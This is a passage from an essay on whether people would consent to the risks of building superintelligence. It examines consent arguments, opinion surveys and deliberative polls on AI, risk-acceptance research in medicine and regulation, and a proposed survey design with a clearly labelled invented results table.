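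In one way, Anna is the easier case for a defender. She thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will come to hate us and wipe us out, but the experts who worry about AI mostly don't expect it to hate anyone. On Häggström's account, a machine needs only goals that differ from ours and a reason to acquire resources to be a threat. Suppose someone explains this to Anna, along with the arguments on the other side, and she lowers her estimate to 10%. If the highest risk she would accept is 15%, she changes her mind, and the defender was right to discount her first answer. If it is 3%, she still refuses and has a better reason for doing so.

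Showing that Anna got her opinion from a film isn't enough to discount it. People who learned about heart attacks from a television drama can still be right to call an ambulance. Her fear of robots might also be only one of her reasons, as it was for Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* but worried more about his job. Bingaman and colleagues found no clear effect from pictures of film robots alone. Seeing a few pictures is different from watching films for a lifetime, but the result is a reason not to assume that films explain much of the opposition.

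Suppose Anna learns all this and stays afraid, although she can't defend her fear. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch discusses the related problem of people who adjust their preferences to fit the few options they have. For example, a woman nobody would employ might stop wanting a job. Enoch thinks such preferences are irrational in a way, but he isn't sure that this matters morally or politically. On his account, what matters is whether they are autonomous, and a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice helped to cause it in the right way.

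By that standard, Anna's fear is her own even if it is irrational, because watching films is not an injustice. The standard could also count against some people who accept the risk. As Bostrom says, people whose lives are going badly could rationally accept a higher risk of death for the chance of something better. If a man would take a 50% risk only because he can't afford a doctor, and his poverty is unjust, his acceptance may be less autonomous than Anna's refusal.

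Beth is harder to discount. A defender might tell her that she has misunderstood her children's interests. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, children with 70 years ahead of them would gain expected years of life from an immediate launch at any risk below 95%. With 3% discounting, the threshold is about 31%, still far above the 5% risk she expects. Beth may not have thought of it this way, and it is fair to show her the numbers. If she then changes her mind, she was one of the opponents the defender had in mind.

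But she may reply that her children already have good lives to look forward to, and that she won't gamble those lives for extra centuries. Many parents would refuse an operation that had a 5% chance of killing their healthy child, even if it would make him live far longer. They would accept a much higher risk if he were dying. To accept Bostrom's comparison with surgery, Beth would have to see every child as a patient with a fatal condition. She can understand the comparison and still reject it because she doesn't consider an ordinary lifespan a disease, and then the defender has no factual error to correct.

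He might tell Beth that refusal is pointless because another company or country will build superintelligence anyway. If that's true, she should know it before she supports a particular ban. But if she then says yes, her answer shows only that she has given up. A shopkeeper who pays one gang because another would otherwise rob him hasn't consented to either gang. Developers who cite the race as a reason to continue also help keep it going.

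### An answer that nobody can check

The defender could also say that a fully rational Beth would accept the risk, so the real Beth can't be fully rational. He could say the same about anyone who refused, however well informed and careful they were. If he defines a fully rational person as one who accepts the risk, no one's answer could count against the ideal-agent claim. We would then learn nothing about people from the claim, since it would be true whatever they were like.

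A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that it, like a theorem in geometry, can be argued for without a survey. People want long and healthy lives, the defender might say, and launching superintelligence would give them more expected years of healthy life. Rational people choose whatever best serves their wants, so they would accept the launch. Anyone who disagrees can challenge one of these premises.

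This answers the charge that the claim is beyond argument, but it also makes evidence about actual people relevant again. Most people do want long and healthy lives, but the argument works only if they want nothing else that the launch would threaten. Beth wants to protect her children from a sudden death, and other people want humanity to continue. A survey can help to measure how much these things matter to people compared with extra years of life. Rationality also does not require anyone to judge gambles by expected years alone, as Bostrom himself allows.

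A defender could make his claim easier to test by stating in advance what he means by "rational". He might mean that people do the arithmetic correctly, have consistent preferences and know the main arguments. Aaronson, a computer scientist, and Häggström, a mathematical statistician, already come fairly close to this standard, and both have thought about AI risk for years. Aaronson would accept a risk of at most 2%, and Häggström's limit is far below what he thinks the present risk is. Neither is an ideal agent, and two people are too few to generalize from. But a defender who claims that clear thinking leads people to accept a much higher risk should be able to identify their mistake.

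### A duty to accept

The ought-to-consent claim avoids these problems because it doesn't predict what anyone would say. Its best philosophical support is Estlund's idea of normative consent. Consent is sometimes void, as when you sign a contract at gunpoint. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too, although most people assume it always works. In his view, if it would be morally wrong for you to refuse, you can be in the same position as if you had agreed.

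This applies even if nobody asked you. Your refusal would have changed nothing, so you lose nothing morally important by not having had the chance to refuse. Although Estlund presents the idea as a theory of authority, he thinks his points also cover things one person does to another, such as medical procedures. That helps a defender of AI, but treating one patient is still very different from endangering everybody.

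A defender whose claim is immune to polls in this way can no longer claim to be doing what people want. Estlund separates two uses of hypothetical consent. When a patient is in a coma, we ask what he would choose, given his actual beliefs and desires. Estlund's example is a saxophonist who also sings. An operation would remove the fingers of his left hand, but without it a disease would stop him from singing. The doctors need to know which loss he would choose, and only facts about him can settle that. When philosophers ask what everyone would agree to if they met some standard of reason or morality, the answer depends on the standard and hardly at all on the individual.

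Normative consent is of the second kind. Estlund considers the objection that it shows nothing about a person's will. If eating a sandwich were the only permissible thing for you to do, you would have eaten it had you done as you should, but this doesn't show whether you were hungry. Similarly, the claim that people would consent to superintelligence if they did their duty doesn't show whether they want it. Estlund thinks that normative consent can justify authority even if it has no connection with what people will. A defender of AI who agrees should argue that people must accept the risk, not that they would.

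Someone who defends the gamble then has to show that people are obliged to accept it, which is harder than showing that it is a good one. Most people think giving a kidney to a stranger is generous but not obligatory, even though the operation kills far fewer than one donor in a hundred. A defender could answer that refusing to give a kidney only withholds help, whereas banning superintelligence stops other people from seeking a cure. That difference is real, but seeking a cure this way also imposes a risk on people who don't want it.

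Under Estlund's theory, a refusal also has its full effect if refusing is not morally wrong. To set aside Beth's answer on these grounds, a defender would have to show that it is immoral, and not just unwise, for a mother to refuse a 5% chance of her children's deaths.

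## What do people say once they are better informed?

A defender of the claim that people would consent might predict that most opponents of AI would change their minds once they knew the facts. Researchers can test this by comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who don't, or by informing a group and seeing whether its answers change. They have done both, but not often, and hardly any of their questions concern catastrophe.

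### People who already know more

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who knew more about AI wanted it regulated more. To test their knowledge, respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images) as a consequence that people fear. About 23% got all three right. Their support for regulation was 0.26 points higher than everyone else's on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for country, age, education, income, politics and several other traits. By comparison, the gap between people with high and low levels of education was 0.66 points.

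This counts a little against the idea that people want rules because they don't understand the technology. But when respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, the more and less knowledgeable groups preferred safety to innovation by similar amounts. They differed mainly in that the more knowledgeable group more strongly preferred governments over technology companies to write the rules.

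Dreksler and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more worried about particular risks. These findings are compatible, just as a doctor can be enthusiastic about a new drug and still think it should require a prescription.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points weaker among well-paid, highly educated professionals than among people with none of these advantages. The researchers consider this consistent with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey comparing AI experts with the American public. A defender of the consent claim might take such gaps as a sign of what everyone would think if they knew what experts know.

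Airline pilots are presumably more relaxed about flying than their passengers, partly because they know how safe it is and partly because people who are terrified of flying rarely become pilots. Likewise, people who expect AI to do terrible harm are less likely to spend a career building it, and those who do build it have salaries and reputations that depend on it.

The same problem affects comparisons within the public. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are worried about AI and want a pause, while the other 500 aren't worried and oppose one. The worried people read more about the subject, so 300 of them know the main facts, compared with 200 of the others. A pollster would find 60% support for a pause among those who know the facts and 40% among those who don't, even if reading had never changed anybody's mind. If the unworried people read more instead, the pollster would find an equally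 misleading gap in the opposite direction.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, apply a more elaborate statistical model to telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. They find that awareness of the European Union's AI rules depends mostly on whether people look for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depends more on people's politics and on whether they think the European rules are adequate. But the model assumes that looking for information can affect attitudes and that attitudes can't affect looking for information, so it can't show whether reading about AI makes people worry about it or the other way round.

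Lundgren and Tallberg's three knowledge questions don't cover the chance of a catastrophe or the size of the benefits, and a person who mostly reads alarming news could easily get the one about deepfakes right. Careless respondents may also exaggerate the gap between high and low scorers, because people who click at random rarely get all three questions right and average 4 on the seven-point scale, which is below the typical answer. However, Lundgren and Tallberg report that their main results hold when they leave out everyone who failed an attention check.

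The adjustment for other traits could bias the result in the opposite direction, because one of those traits is how risky people think AI is. If learning about AI makes people see more risk and therefore want more regulation, adjusting for perceived risk removes part of the effect that a test of the informed-opinion claim is meant to measure.

### Ten arguments in twenty minutes

An experiment avoids these problems by choosing at random who receives information. Most experiments on AI opinion have used one-sided messages. Bingaman et al. and YouGov each gave one group both sides, which had almost no effect on opinion. People don't learn much from a sentence or two, so these results reveal little about what a proper briefing would do.

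The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey with a much fuller briefing. The program, part of the University of Maryland, questioned 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels in the summer of 2025. Respondents first read about what AI can do, including its potential to create life-saving drugs and to detect tumours earlier than doctors can, and then about its dangers. Next, they read a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover.

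Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides and ending with an argument against. Each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84% of them. Each argument against convinced a smaller majority, from 59% for the claim that the market will solve the problem to 69% for the claim that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

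At least 48% of the sample must have found the argument about biased officials convincing and still favoured the tests. They had considered a good argument against regulation and thought there was a better one for it, which is how a defender would want them to decide. The respondents had also read about AI's potential medical benefits, which many polls on regulation don't mention.

However, the Program for Public Consultation didn't ask for people's views of the proposal before the briefing or put the same question to an unbriefed group, so nobody can tell whether the briefing changed anything. The 79% is about as high as support for safety rules in ordinary polls, which suggests that the ten arguments did little to weaken it. Supporters also had more vivid arguments. They could describe a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, some of whom lost their homes, while opponents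 argued in general terms about innovation and cost. A story about a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI could have found sooner might have persuaded more people to oppose the proposal.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had all their respondents read a short introduction before choosing between proposals. It described benefits and risks at similar length, so the preference for safety didn't come from people who had heard only about the risks. But because everyone read an introduction, the study can't show how the introductions affected their choices.

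### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll gives people more time to think about the facts than a briefing alone does. Researchers survey a sample of the public, bring some of the respondents together to discuss the subject and question experts, and then survey that group again. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, the aim is to show "what the entire public would think under good conditions", which is very close to what the informed-opinion claim is about.

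Meta, which owns Facebook, held a large deliberative poll with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and the organisers invited some of those who expressed interest to a weekend of online discussion. Participants received briefing material with arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots. They met in small groups on a video platform that managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. Each group prepared questions for experts who disagreed with one another. 1,545 people took part, and a control group of 1,108 answered the surveys before and after the event but attended no discussions.

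In every country, more participants thought that AI had a positive impact after the weekend than before it.

| Country | Participants | Positive impact, before | Positive impact, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

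Defenders of the claim can fairly cite these figures, since opinion moved in the direction they predict in four separate samples. But the changes are modest, and even the Spanish one wouldn't turn a 40% minority into a majority.

The cause of these changes in opinion is also unclear. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time, and the share of Americans who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. People who find that a chatbot writes good letters learn something about AI, but not whether superintelligence would stay under human control. Participants may also have warmed to AI because they enjoyed the weekend or wanted to agree with the others in their group.

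Some of the rise might have happened without any discussion. Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on the chatbot proposals, but not on the question about AI's impact. The control group's answers could change considerably even though its members had attended nothing. For example, one proposal would let a chatbot designed as an assistant say things that some people might find offensive. Its average rating fell from 5.34 to 4.77 among Americans in the control group, but by only about 0.14 among American participants.

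Chang and colleagues estimate the effect of the weekend by subtracting the change in the control group from the change among participants. Deliberation had a statistically significant effect on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two such results in each country, so the weekend seems to have left most American opinions on these proposals largely unchanged.

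Deliberation's largest effect in the United States was to lower the average rating of letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them, by about 0.6 points. The average rating rose by about 0.5 points for a version in which users know about the practice and can delete their history. Participants as a group became more positive about AI but less willing to let companies do things to them without their knowledge. Agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. So even if information makes people like AI more, it may not make them more willing to let its developers decide for them.

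### The people who don't turn up

Of the 4,082 Americans YouGov interviewed, 1,357 were interested in the discussions, 968 were invited and 393 took part. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more curious about them than those who don't, and weighting can't correct for that difference.

The claim about informed opinion also covers the people who were invited but did not take part. About 41% of the Americans invited took part, and 54.4% of those ended up thinking that AI had a positive impact, which is 22% of everyone invited. The figure for the whole group would stay at 22% if none of the others would have agreed after the same weekend, and would rise to 81% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely. If 47% of them would have agreed, the figure would be about 50%, which was the participants' level of agreement before the weekend.

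Dropout also weakens the comparison with the control group, of whom 61% in the United States completed the second survey. Even if the two groups were alike at first, those who stayed to the end may not have been. Chang and colleagues provide some reassurance for the United States, where participants and the control group gave similar ratings to the proposals about chatbots' sources and users' data before the event, with no statistically significant differences. In Germany, the two groups differed on several of these proposals. Even people who start with the same opinion may respond differently to new information.

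### Who writes the briefing

Some of the organisations that have briefed the public on AI also sell it. Meta chose the four countries for its forum, and all four have many Meta users. An advisory committee checked the briefing material and provided many of the experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a similar event in November 2025 on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The event's industry partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions.

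Outside checks of this kind can catch false or slanted sentences, but they have less effect on the choice of subject. A company that wants to know how its AI agents should behave has no particular reason to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, and a briefing on agents could be accurate and balanced without mentioning extinction.

Disagreement among experts is the hardest thing to present fairly. The briefing from the Program for Public Consultation says that some AI experts think highly capable and autonomous programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider these concerns exaggerated. Both statements are true, but the briefing omits how many experts are on each side and how likely they think the harm is. It also introduces such dangers as "long term or hypothetical", which may lead people to take them less seriously than the biased loan decisions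 it discusses next.

Suppose one camp of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other puts it at 0.1%. A woman who would accept a risk of up to 5% reads a briefing that describes "some experts" and "other experts", and she gives the camps equal weight. She estimates the risk at about 10% and refuses. If the briefing had led her to believe that only one expert in ten was in the worried camp, she would have estimated the risk at about 2% and accepted. The writer of a briefing can therefore determine her answer without saying anything false.

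The writer of the briefing has to decide who counts as an expert before reporting what proportion of them hold each view. A survey of people who build AI systems could give different proportions from one that included philosophers, economists and specialists in nuclear safety. The fairest solution may be to tell participants about several such surveys, which would also show them how uncertain the experts are.

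### What the panels discussed

There is very little evidence on what informed people would say about catastrophic risk. Researchers have run several serious deliberations on AI, but they mostly asked about products and everyday uses.

| Study | People | Information and time | Subject | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 US adults | Briefing and ten arguments, about 20 minutes | Testing AI before it makes important decisions | None for this proposal |
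| Chang and colleagues | 1,545 people in four countries | Briefing, experts and group discussion over a weekend | How chatbots should behave | Before and after, with control groups |

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence gave people much more time. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that her team brought together 40 randomly selected residents from 21 states by video for eight days. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI systems work and how governments regulate them. By the end, nearly all participants felt able to explain what AI is and what it does. Probably no one has come closer to giving ordinary people the knowledge and time that the informed-opinion claim requires.

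But the "high risk" systems that participants discussed were those that use search histories, health records, images of faces and government data. Participants saw benefits in AI that diagnoses illness, and worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is responsible when AI causes harm. Zhang doesn't say how far opinions had moved since the first day. With 40 people, the margin of error on an even split would be about 15 points, so only a very large change would be good evidence about the country as a whole.

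Stanford's other deliberations had similar limits. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation with 202 people from across the United States, a further 52 from Colorado, and control groups for both. Its design would work well for testing the informed-opinion claim, but its subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers Meta's third forum, which was about how AI agents should treat their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* covers 550 people in the United States and India who discussed wearable devices.

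In the 2025 forum on agents, 503 Americans and Indians favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about "high-stakes" ones, by which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab means medical and financial tasks. They were open to using agents for high-stakes tasks with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it completes an action. This gives limited support to a defender who argues that informed people will accept danger on reasonable terms, because a person can cancel a bad payment or see another doctor, and these participants wanted the right to refuse each action.

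The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also helped to check the briefing for that forum, asked the public more directly which risks matter. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that people wanted regulation, worried about misuse and didn't want society to rely too heavily on technology that nobody understands. They cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. If that is typical, a briefing that covered only the probability of catastrophe and the size of the benefits would leave out who would be in charge, which people want to know before they answer.

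## How have surveys tested consent to other risks, and what would a proper test for AI ask?

Most polls about AI don't state a risk or a benefit, so they can't show what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Researchers have tried to measure acceptable risk in other fields since the 1960s. Their studies of technology, emergency medicine and the value of health show how a survey of acceptable AI risk could work and where it is likely to go wrong.

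### What people put up with and what they accept

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025), tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. For activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

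Starr's first finding counts against Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because a patient chooses her operation. If the ratio of 1,000 applied here, someone who would accept a 2% risk of death from an operation would accept only a 0.002% risk from a technology that other people imposed on her.

But Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with. A family living beside a chemical plant may not know the danger, or may not be able to afford to move. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly instead. 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They also said how much riskier each could acceptably be, or how much safer it would need to be.

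Participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, and they saw little relation between how risky something was and how much good it did. If Starr's assumption had been right, they would have been roughly content with the existing levels of risk. Still, they called higher risks acceptable when the benefits were greater, so they weren't demanding zero risk. They also tolerated less risk from hazards that were unfamiliar, dreaded or likely to kill many people at once, all of which describe an AI catastrophe.

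The participants were not typical Americans, and they could ask for safer cars without giving anything up. Even so, the study is a good reason not to infer that people consent to a technology's risks just because they continue to live with it.

Regulators set numerical limits for many hazards, but these limits don't reveal a single level of risk that society accepts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the UK Health and Safety Commission treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office sets that threshold at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Some rules also divide the permitted probability by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be a billion billion times less likely than one that killed eight. Nobody could show that a new technology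 met that standard, and the regulators who wrote such rules surely had local accidents in mind.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, write that it is still unclear what thresholds would suit AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, modelled on the process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. But experts set that standard by consensus, so the process is a poor model for finding out what the public would accept.

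### Patients who can't be asked

Doctors who study treatments for cardiac arrest or severe head injuries often can't get consent from their patients in time. Since 1996, American rules have let them enrol these patients without consent, but only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part offers the patient some prospect of benefit. Researchers must also consult the local community before they start.

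In a study published in 2003, Katie McClure and colleagues asked more than 500 patients and visitors in emergency departments about enrolling patients in research without prior consent. About 70% said they wouldn't object to being enrolled this way, but only 49% thought the practice acceptable. So at least a fifth wouldn't have minded for themselves but didn't endorse the practice. A survey about AI should likewise ask both whether people would take the risk and whether a company may take it for them without asking.

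Julie Potter and colleagues (2013) later surveyed about 200 survivors of a trial of blood-sugar control in intensive care, and more than nine in ten said they would have agreed to take part. This gives some support to arguments that rely on hypothetical consent. However, about a quarter of the trial's patients died within 90 days and could not be asked. People who know that a risk turned out well for them may also find it easier to say they would have taken it.

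Researchers can also test a prediction of consent against the patient's own answer, and even people close to a patient can get a single yes-or-no answer wrong. In 2001 Michael Coppolino and Lynn Ackerson described two imaginary studies to 100 patients awaiting heart surgery and, separately, to the people who would decide for them if they couldn't. When the decider said yes, the patient had said no in 16% of cases for the less risky study and about 20% for the riskier one.

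### Trading years and risking death

Health economists have two standard ways to measure how much people value their health. One is the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between staying as she is and having a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. The researcher varies the risk of death until the patient has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 10% risk, her present health scores 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

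In a time trade-off, she chooses between a longer life in her present health and a shorter one in full health. If she values nine years in full health the same as ten in her present health, her score is again 0.9. The same patient often scores higher on the standard gamble, because people who would give up some time may still hate to risk immediate death. So a pollster can't work out what chance of catastrophe people would accept just by asking how much they value extra years.

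The study of hospital patients that Bostrom cites, which Joel Tsevat and colleagues published in 1998, used the time trade-off. On average, its 414 patients aged 80 and over thought a year in their present health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health. Answers varied widely, and 6% would have traded the year for two weeks or less in excellent health.

The average prediction of the 300 people who would have decided for these patients was off by only 0.05 on the scale, or about 18 days in a year. But one in five of them underestimated the patient's score by at least 0.25, or three months. Their predictions were therefore much more accurate for the group than for individuals. This somewhat helps a defender who claims only that most people would accept the risk of AI, although even the group's average was biased.

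Answers to such questions can also depend on how the researcher describes the risk. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but killed 10 patients in 100 straight away. Radiation was chosen by 18% of people who were told how many patients would live, and by 44% of those who were told how many would die. A fair question therefore has to give both the number who would live and the number who would die.

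Respondents can also misunderstand very small probabilities. In a 1997 study by Lisa Schwartz and colleagues, only about one in five women tested could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. A respondent who would accept a 0.1% risk but not a 1% risk may need help to see which one the question is about.

### The Australian survey

At least one survey, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, has asked the public to weigh a stated probability of AI catastrophe against stated benefits. Noetel (2026) reports the results, from 933 Australians, in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

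| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would not accept it |
| A 10-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority support it |
| Safety standard for AI systems | 94% want at least that of commercial aviation |
| Should the government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% managing risks |

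The first result is the closest to a direct test of the idea that people would accept any gamble that raises their expected years of good life. Someone with 40 years left who took this gamble would have a 99% chance of 60 years, or 59.4 expected years, even if the catastrophe killed everyone. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, she would accept any risk up to 33%. Half the sample refused at 1%, even though the bargain was also thought to include an end to climate change. Some may have doubted that AI could deliver these benefits, but the result is strong evidence that many people don't choose by expected years alone.

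This result is weaker evidence against the claim that most people would accept *some* risk. If half refused, up to half may have been willing to accept 1% or more, and some who refused might have accepted 0.1%. With 933 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the survey doesn't show whether a majority would take this gamble. But about half the sample is stricter than Aaronson, whose limit is 2%.

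Support for delay is harder to interpret because it depends on what people thought they would lose by waiting. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at a 5% risk gives people 1,330 expected years of life, and waiting ten years for a risk of 0.5% gives them about 1,094. If a successful launch added only 20 years to life, the figures would be 57 and 55, so people would lose very little by waiting. A 50-year delay is a much bigger sacrifice, since 71% of people alive now would die before it ended. Those who support it are either thinking of other people or overlooking the treatments they would miss.

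They may also have overstated their willingness to wait for a cure because the choice was hypothetical. In a 2005 review of studies that compared real and hypothetical payments, James Murphy and colleagues found that people typically said they would pay about a third more than they actually paid. A respondent who has just learned that she has cancer might answer differently about waiting.

Noetel relies heavily on a comparison with aviation. He says that, going by expert forecasts, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, as if five Dreamliner jets crashed every day. The arithmetic is roughly right, since five daily crashes with 300 people on each plane would kill about 550,000 people a year, compared with about 150 who die on commercial flights. But the comparison presents a small chance of an enormous disaster as a steady stream of deaths, and people may feel differently about the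 two. Respondents who want AI systems to be as safe as airliners may also have had chatbots or self-driving cars in mind. The 1% question is much better evidence about consent because it specifies both the catastrophe and the reward.

### A model questionnaire

*Should we build ASI*, a web page that puts superintelligence to a "global vote", states the gamble more plainly than any of the national polls. It offers a 90% chance of utopia, with every disease cured and people living as long as they want, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. The vote includes the right elements, but its voters are self-selected, see only one level of risk, and can't choose to wait. The following question is just as direct and adds an alternative.

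> Suppose that a company could switch on a superintelligent AI this year. Experts disagree about how dangerous this would be, but for this question please imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. In 990 of them all goes well, and within five years new medicine gives everyone 20 more years of healthy life. In the other 10, everyone on Earth dies. If the company waits ten years, everyone will die in only 1 of the 1,000 worlds, but people who die while waiting will miss the new medicine. Would you agree to the company switching it on this year? (Yes / No / Don't know)

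The respondent then sees a higher risk if she said yes and a lower one if she said no, until her answer changes. The highest risk she accepts is her acceptable-risk threshold, to the nearest step. Six steps would be enough: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Because the first number people see can influence their later answers, each respondent should start at a random step.

An earlier survey shows why the answer scale needs small steps. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people used a slider with 1% steps to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction in the next decade or two. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times their estimate. The slider also started at zero, which may have pulled answers down.

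Four other features of the question should vary at random:

- the benefit, either 20 more healthy years or a life expectancy of 1,400 years;
- the timing, with the new medicine arriving either five or 30 years after the launch;
- the alternative, either waiting ten years for a tenth of the risk or never building the system;
- the people at risk, either everyone on Earth or only the respondent, who would be deciding about a treatment for herself.

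This gives 16 versions. With 16,000 respondents, 1,000 would see each version, and researchers could estimate the effect of any one feature by comparing 8,000 people with another 8,000. The margin of error on that difference would be about 1.5 points.

The last feature would test whether Aaronson's 2% and Bostrom's 97% differ because one concerns everyone and the other concerns a single life.

The wording has to be specific about the disaster too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put it at 5% or more, but a person might accept a higher chance of losing power to machines than of dying. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because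 he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. The model question partly addresses his complaint by presenting its probability as a supposition. The researchers could test whether the supposition itself alarms people by asking a random half of the sample to estimate the real risk before they see the gamble, and the other half afterwards.

Everyone should also answer a comprehension check, such as "In how many of the 1,000 worlds does everyone die?" Researchers should report the results with and without those who fail, because dropping them would exclude many people with little schooling. They should also ask anyone who refuses even the smallest risk whether any risk would be small enough. Häggström, who is much more cautious than Aaronson, says he wouldn't object to a dangerous driving manoeuvre if its chance of killing him were 1 in 10³⁰. Someone who still refuses a risk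 that small is rejecting the bargain altogether, perhaps because she doesn't want superintelligence even if it is safe.

Following McClure, interviewers would end by asking whether the company may go ahead without asking the public. They would also ask people who refused what had mattered most to them, so that a defender of the consent claim could check their reasons for factual mistakes. A month later, the same people would answer the same version of the gamble again.

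### An invented result

The table shows what two of the 16 versions might produce. In both, the benefit is 20 more years of healthy life, arriving within five years, and everyone is at risk. All the figures are invented.

| Highest risk accepted | Alternative: never build it | Alternative: wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None of those offered | 22% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 14% |
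| 1% | 18% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 4% | 1% |
| Don't know | 14% | 15% |

The share of people who would accept a given risk includes everyone whose threshold is at least that high. When the alternative is never building the system, 56% would accept a 0.1% risk, 44% a 1% risk and 26% a 5% risk. When they can wait ten years, the figures fall to 39%, 25% and 11%. This difference is an effect of the options offered, and the same people could reasonably give both sets of answers.

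The two columns resemble the two risk limits that regulators in other industries often set, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes. Nobody may exceed the upper limit, and companies above the lower one must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The "never" column shows which risks people reject outright, and the "wait" column shows which ones they would rather spend ten years reducing.

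At a risk of 1%, 44% in the "never" column accept, 42% refuse and 14% don't know. Neither side has a majority, but a newspaper that left out the undecided could report that 51% of people with an opinion would accept the risk, even though the gap between the two sides is well within the margin of error. If 330 of the 440 people who accepted the risk did so again in the re-interview a month later, only a third of the sample would have accepted it both times.

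Researchers can do all this without knowing the true probability of catastrophe. Suppose a defender of AI development thinks the risk is 0.1% and a critic thinks it is 5%. They could still agree, from the same table, that most people would accept a 0.1% risk but refuse a 5% risk if the only alternative were never building the system.

### Rules to fix in advance

After seeing such a table, each side could choose the column that suits it, so the researchers should publish their rules before they interview anyone. A defender of the claim would first have to name the risk she says people would accept and the alternative she has in mind.

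| Version of the claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present-opinion claim | More than half of all respondents, including the undecided, accept the named risk in both interviews | More than half refuse it in both interviews |
| Informed-opinion claim | More than half accept it in a random group that gets a balanced briefing and time for discussion | More than half of that group refuse it |
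| Ideal-agent claim | Weakly: acceptance rises as people correct errors in their reasoning | Weakly: acceptance stays low or falls as they do |
| Ought-to-consent claim | Nothing directly | Very weakly: most people still refuse after careful thought |

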